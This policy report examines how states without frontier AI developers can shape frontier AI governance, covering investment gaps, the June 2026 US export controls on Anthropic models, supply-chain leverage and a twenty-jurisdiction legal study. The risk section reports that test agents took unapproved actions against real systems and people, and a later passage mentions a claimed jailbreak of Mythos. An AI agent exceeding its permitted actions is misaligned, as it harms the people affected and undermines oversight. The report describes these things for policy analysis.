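# Governing frontier AI beyond the United States, the European Union and China: how other states and AI developers could coordinate

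## Who builds frontier AI, and which states must govern it from outside?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models. But people in almost every country use them, and a model can cause harm outside the country where its developer works. Governments elsewhere, including those of the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Norway, have responded with national laws, joint declarations, public testing institutes and agreements with developers.

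### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as translating, answering medical questions and writing software, and other firms build their products on top of it. Developers train one by running enormous quantities of text, images and code through a network of adjustable numbers, then tune the result for usefulness and safety. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made "general-purpose AI" a legal category, covering any model that "displays significant generality" and handles a wide range of tasks competently. "Frontier" describes how a model compares with others of its time. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that generality describes the range of tasks a model performs, so many general-purpose models are far from the frontier.

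A phrase like "near the highest level" is hard to enforce, so legislators set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose base model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Above it, the EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", and the provider owes extra duties.

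As of December 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offer the strongest models on the market. Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, compete with them. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and others train their own models and release some as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are near the frontier and cost very little to obtain, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

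Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* breaks down the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models by company and country. Of 95 notable models from 2025, OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The United States accounted for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for five, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list, and Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry later counted 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Models can also qualify through citations or historical interest, so the list includes many that are not frontier AI and, if anything, overstates the role of countries other than the United States and China.

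### The gap in money and computing power

Training at the frontier costs more than almost any government outside the United States and China has been prepared to spend. Stanford HAI gives these totals for private investment in AI companies:

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (billion dollars) | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 50 |
| China | 12.4 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 1 |
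| France | 4.4 | 1 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 1 |
| India | 4.1 | not listed |
| Germany | 3.9 | not listed |
| Singapore | 1.8 | not listed |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 5 |
| Japan | 1.1 | not listed |

Countries other than the United States and China together accounted for about 46 billion of the 344.7 billion dollars in private investment worldwide, less than a sixth of the American figure. Private investment is an imperfect gauge because it leaves out state money. Chinese government funds put an estimated 184 billion dollars into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. South Korea, near the bottom of the table for investment but third for models, announced 75 billion dollars for domestic AI in June 2025, according to the London think tank Chatham House.

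Spending on data centres and chips is larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend as much as 828 billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expects to spend the most of the five, 220 billion, and SpaceX the least, up to 88 billion. The European Commission's programme for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, is much smaller. The Commission opened the tender in July 2026, and Brookings puts the programme's total public and private funding at about 30 billion euros (roughly 35 billion dollars) over several years. That is well under half of what SpaceX alone may spend in 2026.

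AI computing power, like investment, is concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent or so overstates what other states control, because a company from one country can own a data centre in another. Abu Dhabi, for instance, is to host a large computing cluster for OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

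### Risks that cross borders

Countries that train no frontier models worry mostly about three dangers. The first is weapons uplift, in which a model significantly increases someone's ability to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread across borders, wherever the model's developer is based. The second and most familiar danger is cyberattack. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can do so against a hospital or power grid in any country. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system.

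Schwab and colleagues single out weapons uplift and loss of control because they think these risks arise with advanced general-purpose models and not with narrow systems such as a credit-scoring program. Loss of control was long the most speculative risk on the list. In July 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unapproved action against real systems and people during tests. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task on its own.) The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. An agent that oversteps its instructions in a test is still far from a system nobody can shut down.

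### Why the developer's home state has the strongest hand

A model acquires its dangerous abilities during training, and every product other firms build on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. A regulator who sees only one finished application, such as a customer-service chatbot, may be unable to tell what the underlying model can do.

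The state where a developer has its headquarters is best placed to intervene early. It can require tests before release and license or tax the company, and its courts can reach the company's managers and records. Its power also extends to customers abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, which Chatham House names as a growing worry even among US allies. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Other governments can still regulate the hospitals, banks and online platforms that use a model, and they can set conditions for selling in their markets, but they have less direct control over the model itself.

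A government with the power to regulate frontier AI may not use it. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes an unresolved tension between the US federal government, which is preoccupied with its race against China, and states such as California and New York, which have passed their own AI laws.

Discussions of AI governance usually group the European Union with the United States and China, but the EU is included for its market and its laws. No company headquartered in the EU trains models above the Californian line. The EU's market is too large for developers to ignore, and it has the most developed body of law for general-purpose models, including additional duties for those with systemic risk. How much that law will achieve is disputed. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, holds that it has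 faltered, with repeated delays and weak political support for enforcing it against frontier developers.

### What counts as a middle power

Influential states below the superpowers are usually called "middle powers". Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century diplomat, used the term for states strong enough to stand without help from others, and Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War. In *The Middle Power Moment*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Patrick (2026) finds no agreed definition or list of middle powers. The term could cover most of the G20 apart from the United States and China. Some of those governments would reject the label, since India expects to be a great power, Brazil prefers to call itself "major" or "emerging", and France and the United Kingdom still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Patrick also thinks that conduct matters,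 and that an effective middle power works on shared problems and acts independently, which a large, well-armed state may fail to do.

Writers on AI have narrowed the term "middle power" in different ways. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* defines AI middle powers by wealth, as the "most advanced economies" other than the United States and China. Chatham House defines them by ambition, as countries that cannot compete in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. Its list ranges from Singapore, third in the world on one index of AI capacity, to Vietnam, which is 58th. Others just list states. CERRE groups the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Singapore "and others" and admits that the set is not fully homogeneous. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, adds Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

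Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. It currently hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate the development of models, but it has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They dropped wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for providers, and would not reflect that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Their sample covers nineteen states and territories plus the EU itself. It omits Norway, which seems to qualify.

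This definition is the most useful for the question of who can govern frontier AI, because the states it covers must all govern models built by companies outside their jurisdiction. Its weakness is that well over a hundred states host no frontier developer, so which of them count depends on the other half of the definition, and how much market or influence is enough is a matter of judgement. States in the same position may also want different things. For many of these governments, access to computing power and a share of the economic benefits are at least as pressing as safety.

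France and Canada are hard to classify because France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers, because outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 put the computing power used to train each company's models below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That classification depends on the estimates, and one large training run could change it. Because the threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps moving, a company could also cross it and remain far behind the leaders. Mistral promotes itself as a frontier company, but Brookings is more skeptical, citing its small size and its growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Cohere has looked abroad to expand, and in April 2026 Goldman reported on the company's deal with Aleph Alpha, a German company.

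The United Kingdom is hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but has an American parent company, and Stanford HAI classes DeepMind's research under Google. Most writers nevertheless treat the country as a middle power.

France and Germany belong to the EU, whose AI Act applies in both, but they are also middle powers with their own budgets, companies and diplomatic interests. Schwab and colleagues and Chatham House both list France, Germany and the EU separately. Countries such as Japan and Brazil, by contrast, have no bloc of that size to legislate on their behalf.

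### Promises, soft law and binding law

The rules that these states and the developers have produced differ greatly in force. A voluntary commitment is a promise, usually by a company, that no authority can enforce. Soft law sets out what governments or international bodies expect, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. An example is the Hiroshima Process of 2023, in which the G7 countries addressed the developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Binding law, such as the AI Act, creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, while a treaty binds the states that ratify it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

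Voluntary commitments and legal duties can overlap. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but those that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies may also keep a voluntary commitment because customers or insurers have come to expect it.

Much of the argument concerns a few devices that can take any of these forms. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. An evaluation body is a public institute that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. A safety threshold is a line set in advance that, when crossed, triggers a duty such as testing, reporting, safeguards or a halt. Some thresholds, like California's, are based on the number of operations used in training, and others on what a model can do, such as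 giving real help in making a biological weapon. A red line forbids a use or behaviour in all circumstances. The legal form matters because a company can rewrite a threshold in its own safety framework when a competitor pulls ahead, whereas only the legislature can change one in a statute.

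## What leverage does a state without a frontier developer have?

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations had been using it since April under Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers get comparable tools. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join, in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook, in *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen of them, all friendly to the United States, including Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

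Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the US government cut foreigners off from two newer Anthropic models. Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, had gone to a smaller set of users. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to send either model abroad or to let a foreigner use it inside the United States. The letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Brookings reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

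An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got the model to ignore its safeguards. The government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to hold back the release, and now wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow trick, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could find without one.

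The restrictions were lifted in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported no change for Fable 5. That same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few "trusted partners". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the government had asked for this limit, but said such a process should not become the norm. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access, all with government approval. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the government later dropped the limit on GPT-5.6 too. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the GPT-5.6 limit as a bar on public release, whereas OpenAI presented it as a request it had chosen to meet.

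### The legal basis and the response abroad

The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department this power. Just Security notes that the department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which Harvard Law Review found odd because the section covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. The letter also invoked a power to set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", according to HEAL Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knows of no earlier case in which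 the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

Foreign governments had no published licensing rule to plan around. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing models before release, but the testing was voluntary and the order deliberately avoided licensing. In OpenAI's case, there seems to have been no formal order that anyone could have challenged.

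Politicians in the United Kingdom, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded by calling access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", Tom's Hardware reported. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders among those demanding AI sovereignty. The Decoder reported that the European Commission said it was assessing the practical impact, and that European experts disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted huge joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The Commission and Canada both published plans for technological sovereignty at about this time, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.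 France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it would replace the American data firm Palantir with a French supplier, the German Marshall Fund notes in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

None of these accounts mentions a government threatening to withhold anything from the United States. DW reported that the controls ended after Anthropic promised Lutnick, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. So as far as anyone has reported, only the US government and Anthropic took part in the bargaining that restored access for Japanese banks and British hospitals.

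Another commentary for the IAPP disputes that the United States meant to cut Europe off. It argues that the government had a safety concern and used the only legal tool available, export control, which happens to apply by nationality. That is plausible, since American users lost the models too. But that motive would not have helped the cyber defenders in partner countries whom the ban covered, as Chatham House points out in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

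### Chips and the machines that make them

It is unclear whether any of these governments could have made Washington hesitate, though some have strong leverage on paper. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates a "G7+" group of countries as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. But the G7 includes the United States, so the group's strength is little evidence of what the Netherlands or Japan could withhold from Washington.

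The Dutch firm ASML is the best test of this leverage, because no company controls its part of the supply chain more completely. Its lithography machines project light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits. ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the most advanced chips require. Its only competitor in the older generation of machines, known as DUV immersion, is Nikon of Japan.

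From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML selling DUV immersion machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan asked former officials on both sides whether ASML had given the Dutch any leverage. At first glance, it seems that it had. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, which a senior official called a "down payment" to allies. The two governments then reached a deal in January 2023, but Dutch controls did not follow until June, and ASML still received licences to keep shipping after that. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

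Little of this turns out to be evidence of Dutch leverage. The negotiators had agreed the slow timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024, after the Americans had noticed the surge in shipments and complained. In October 2023 the United States also extended its own export law to less advanced ASML machines. When asked why they had not gone further sooner, former US officials mostly cited the Biden administration's attachment to alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

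ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage over the United States because the company depends so heavily on it. ASML builds its extreme ultraviolet machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and a subsidiary in San Diego makes their light source. The foreign direct product rule also lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, they would hurt American chip companies, but they would also ruin ASML and hurt its suppliers. ASML spent 16 billion euros on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

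Dylan concludes that a supply-chain position gives a state real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace the product, would lose more than the state if supply were interrupted, and cannot make the state back down by retaliating in the same industry or in finance or defence. The Netherlands met the first condition but probably not the other two. The Dutch case is only one example, and it is an imperfect guide because the dispute was about sales to China, not access to AI. It also took place under a US president who disliked coercing allies, and an administration more willing to do so would presumably have pushed harder.

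Japan's position is broader than the Dutch one and less visible. Besides Nikon's machines, Japan supplies materials and precision equipment for chipmaking. It could slow deliveries or give other buyers priority, but Washington could retaliate against Japan's own AI plans. According to Brookings, Noetra, the consortium building Japanese models for robots and industry, intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington can attach licence conditions to all of them.

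Taiwan has TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which manufactures for Nvidia and others. No customer could replace it quickly. But Taiwan is in danger of a conflict with China and would look to the United States for help, so it is hard to imagine a Taiwanese government stopping shipments in a dispute over access to an AI model. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that keep an AI processor supplied with data. An embargo would first hurt Korean firms' own sales, and South Korea also relies on American protection.

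Writers disagree about what to do with such assets. Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are valuable in almost any future, while Brookings warns against ever using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. The Dutch case supports Brookings on threats, but governments can also make offers. Chatham House suggests that they negotiate with developers to trade a specialised capability for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. A government needs much less nerve to make that offer than to impose an embargo. However, the deal would bind only the developer, and it wasn't the developer that cut off access in June.

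### Sites, skills and customers

Developers also need electricity and places to build. The Gulf states have abundant energy and capital, and Norway and Canada have cold climates and hydropower. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, in return for access to advanced models and American investment. Forethought recommends that other states make the same trade, hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It argues that developers would gain as well, since computing capacity abroad gives them more bargaining power with their own government.

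Hosting data centres takes up grid capacity that homes and other industries could have used, and not every country has enough to spare. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that some British data-centre projects face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. Hosting also doesn't put a model beyond Washington's reach. Lutnick's letter covered exports to any location outside the United States, so a server in Abu Dhabi would have shut down too. A host could respond by cutting the power, but that would leave it with an idle data centre full of American chips.

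The United Kingdom's best asset is its skill in testing. Cavanaugh and Singer say its AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models, and they credit developers' trust in the institute. The institute also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. This expertise costs far less than a chip plant, and using it offends nobody because developers want the results. It gives Britain early knowledge of what a model can do and a chance to be heard by its developers. But it is of little use as a threat. A developer that lost British testers could still turn to the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and the June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for an ally's experts.

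Talent is harder for a state to use as leverage, since researchers can leave. American laboratories rely on people from elsewhere, as became clear when the June order locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of the company's best models. A government can try to keep researchers at home with salaries, computing power and interesting work, and it can block foreign takeovers. Chatham House calls the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014, for over 500 million dollars, "a major strategic loss" for the United Kingdom. But if a government blocks such sales, founders and investors may go where they can sell freely. Skilled officials also help. Interviewees in the ASML case thought that the Dutch had gained from a small team able to argue the technical details with the Americans.

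A state also has leverage as a market for frontier AI. Forethought argues that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more a developer loses by cutting it off. A single Indian firm, Tata Consultancy Services, is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Forethought also suggests that middle powers buy shares in developers once these are publicly traded. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) adds that developers want their clients' trust and a stable digital system, and that countries could bargain over both as a bloc. Governments can also attach legal conditions to selling in their markets.

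Customers have leverage over the company, but in June the government made the decision. Anthropic withdrew a model within hours, even though by its own account it had deployed that model to hundreds of millions of people. It did protest, and revenue from abroad gives a developer a reason to lobby for its foreign users. But adoption increases dependence as fast as it builds influence. A hospital system that runs on one model has more to lose from a cut-off than the developer does.

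### Which assets keep their value as the technology changes?

The value of this leverage depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026, build four scenarios from two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best systems outperform free or cheap ones.

Winter-Levy and colleagues define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three worlds suggest where each belongs. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the variables, except for the point about supply-chain positions, which they single out as useful nearly everywhere and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most.

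| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Assets that gain or hold value | Assets that lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chipmaking equipment, chip manufacture, memory; data-centre sites if Washington permits exports | Customers, testing expertise |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Testing expertise, trusted data-centre sites, supply-chain positions | Customers in states outside the trusted group |
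| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Talent, energy, chips to run models | Testing expertise as a bargaining asset |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Customers, talent for putting AI to use | Supply-chain positions, at least as a source of political influence |

In Chokepoint World, computing power drives the gains in AI, developers learn to stop rivals copying their models, and the United States has strong reason to ration access. A state gets less leverage from its customers if the US government will not let developers serve them. It gets more from hosting companies that make chips or chipmaking machines, since every advance requires more of their products. The ASML case still suggests caution, because Washington would have more at stake and be readier to retaliate.

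If progress is slower and the gap is large, there is time to negotiate over who gets which model. A state that can show it will guard a model well, and can test it competently, is a natural candidate for the upper tier. Britain would do better in this scenario than in any other, and the United Arab Emirates could also do well.

If the gap between the leading models and the rest is small, a country that loses access to an American model can switch to one nearly as good, so access stops being the main worry. If progress is also fast, the advantage goes to countries with the engineers, electricity and chips to reorganise their economies quickly. If progress is slow, it goes to countries that adopt AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) describes adoption as the one race that middle powers can lead. But when many developers can produce dangerous capabilities, and some give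 their models away, a government may be unable to keep those capabilities from spreading even if it has excellent relations with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The evidence is mixed on which world the present most resembles. The June restrictions look like the beginning of Chokepoint World, and Winter-Levy and colleagues read them that way. But in the same month Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and cheap Chinese open-weight models are already close behind. If Anthropic is right, an American cut-off would hurt badly for some months and then matter less.

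### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the restrictions, describes four strategies. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share (pool resources with other states), or hedge by mixing suppliers.

Specialising suits Chokepoint World, but it requires a large bet, years in advance, on which component will be scarce. Chatham House advises countries to choose one or two niches after an audit of what they already do well. Alignment suits Tiered Access, where a loyal partner can hope to be among the first to get access. Chatham House acknowledges that this is a bet on the superpower remaining willing to provide access, and recommends written agreements that state when either side may suspend the arrangement. After June, an ally would need a guarantee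 from the US government, because an export order overrides a guarantee from a developer.

A state that shares its leverage with others loses some control over its own policy, and large groups move slowly, as the EU shows. Chatham House thinks that smaller groups, such as the Nordic or the Gulf states, might coordinate more easily. Sharing leverage is mainly useful for defence, because a group is harder to isolate than a single state. The Netherlands could not have withstood American retaliation alone, but a group that included the countries that make lithography machines, chips and memory might hold out longer if its members trusted one another to stay in.

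Hedging works best when the gap between the best models and the others is small, because a hedger has no real alternatives if the best models pull far ahead. Japan, the example in the paper, uses American chips and cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. An organisation set up this way in June would have moved its work to another model, perhaps with some loss of quality. But hedging requires permanent staff who can make American, European and Chinese products work together, and it may make all three suppliers suspicious.

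These strategies can overlap, and most governments will mix them. Japan hedges, specialises in parts of chipmaking and has also joined an American-led bloc.

### Does joining Pax Silica add to a state's leverage?

That bloc is Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Brookings counts 24 signatories. Japan and South Korea joined early. The EU followed in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France and within about three weeks of EU citizens losing access to two American models.

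Membership probably helps a state against China. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, and a country that might face a Chinese embargo on them is better off with partners who have agreed to build other sources. Brookings is wary of the initiative but accepts that it offers this kind of protection.

The effect is closer to the reverse when a state deals with Washington. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. In the draft, officials write that a state that signs Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target appears to be China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings points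 out that the wording could also cover a project among Japan, South Korea and Europe that had nothing to do with China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

If the United States enforces that rule, members give up using their supply positions together, the strategy that would give them the most leverage. They do not seem to have received access to frontier models in exchange. Brookings mentions no guarantee of access, and the June order treated Japanese and South Korean users the same as other foreign users.

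A government has the most leverage before it agrees to join the American supply chain. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes middle powers as increasingly important partners, customers and suppliers, and describes the American chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. The United States wants these countries to join, so those still outside could ask in return for notice before any future cut-off, or an exemption for hospitals and cyber defenders. Existing members can ask too, but they have less to offer, and if they left, the United States could retaliate with licence conditions on advanced processors, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through defence ties.

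## What do laws outside the US, EU and China already require of frontier developers?

A large market gives a government influence over frontier developers only if its laws impose requirements on them. Hardly any laws outside the United States, the EU and China do. Among other countries, only South Korea has binding safety duties for the companies that build the most capable models, and its government has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

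The fullest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions in June and July 2026. They found many measures, but most are advisory, and most of the binding ones apply to companies and public bodies that use AI.

### How the twenty-jurisdiction study works

The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for languages they could work in, so it does not represent middle powers in general. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. They found 101 qualifying documents and searched each one, section by section, for instructions in four areas.

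Systemic risk assessment means working out whether AI could cause serious harm across a whole sector or society. Evaluation and verification covers testing a model and checking its developer's claims about it. The third area includes prohibitions and any means of detecting breaches. The fourth is the duty to report serious incidents, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

The researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" when a full search found no provisions in an area and an outside expert on the country knew of none. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Recording absences lets readers distinguish a country with no incident-reporting duty from one that nobody checked. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has 32 provisions in the other three areas and a confirmed absence in reporting.

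The study stops at 30 July 2026. It leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules there, so the data may miss some of the strictest limits on AI and weapons. It also leaves out court rulings, and it excludes companies' voluntary commitments because a company has no mandate to govern.

Anthropic's Claude Opus located passages and proposed classifications for about 80 percent of the records, and a researcher then checked each one against the original text. No one on the team read Korean, Arabic, German or Hebrew fluently enough, so the team relied on machine translation, translation back into the original language, and experts to settle disagreements. This procedure is reasonable, but it makes errors more likely for Korea, the most important case.

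### What the numbers mean

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, according to the study's abstract, but its conclusion gives the number as fifteen. The results table lists an evaluation provision for Taiwan while the text says Taiwan has none, which may explain the difference. Both numbers overstate the laws in force, because Chile qualifies only through a bill that has not passed.

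| Area | Jurisdictions with a provision | Most common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | 16 | Fewer than a quarter of provisions send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | 16 | Most provisions name a kind of test without saying what counts as failing it |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 18 | More than half of the prohibitions give nobody the job of noticing a breach |
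| Serious incident reporting | 12, two of them only through EU law | Only three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence |

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are binding. More than half of those come from the EU, with 26, and Brazil, with 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU. These counts are a rough measure of strength. The researchers recorded each section of a document separately, so a law divided into many short sections counts for more than one with a single sweeping article. Three quarters of the binding documents also never define the kind of AI they apply to, which can leave developers unsure whether a rule applies to them.

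Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues count, 90 ban uses, 24 ban capabilities and 13 ban harmful outcomes. Regulators can test a model for a dangerous capability before its release, but they can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it. Use bans are easier to write because criminal and election law usually forbids the underlying conduct already. Capability bans have no such precedent, and only about a fifth are binding. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

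The gap between activity and obligation is biggest for evaluation, where only six of 136 provisions are binding. Ninety permit or require an organisation to assess itself, while 30 allow for an independent assessor. Only two include the obvious test for weapons uplift, which is how much a model adds to the harm a person could already do without it. One is in the EU's Code of Practice and the other is in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own methods.

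The study's main finding is probably right that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, although its chapter on evaluation contradicts this by counting Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. In the English text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests help for companies that want a certificate. Korea's actual safety duty is in Article 32, which the study classifies as risk assessment.

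All of these results are limited because the researchers recorded what documents require and had little means of seeing what companies do in response. They interviewed experts on only three countries, Canada, Chile and Japan, and in two of those the interviews showed that non-binding guidance had changed behaviour. The framework also draws on the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, so the EU was likely to come out as the most complete.

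### South Korea: a binding duty with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials presented the Act as the first national law to set safety requirements for frontier systems. The EU's AI Act is older, so this claim is true only if the EU is not counted as a country.

The Act covers generative AI, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI. The rules on generative AI are about telling users what they are dealing with. High-impact AI is defined by its use, and the list of uses in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes assessing schoolchildren. Only the rules on high-performance AI are aimed at frontier models.

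Those rules cover a model only if its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), BSA's comments on draft safety rules, lists these conditions. BSA is a software industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere.

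Critics thought the first condition would leave the law with nothing to regulate. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* objected that very few models would ever reach that threshold. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model anywhere yet met it, though the government expected some to. The objection is weaker now that California uses the same number to define frontier models. Developers are now more likely to avoid the law through the other two conditions, since they could concede that a model is large and still dispute that its risk is broad and serious.

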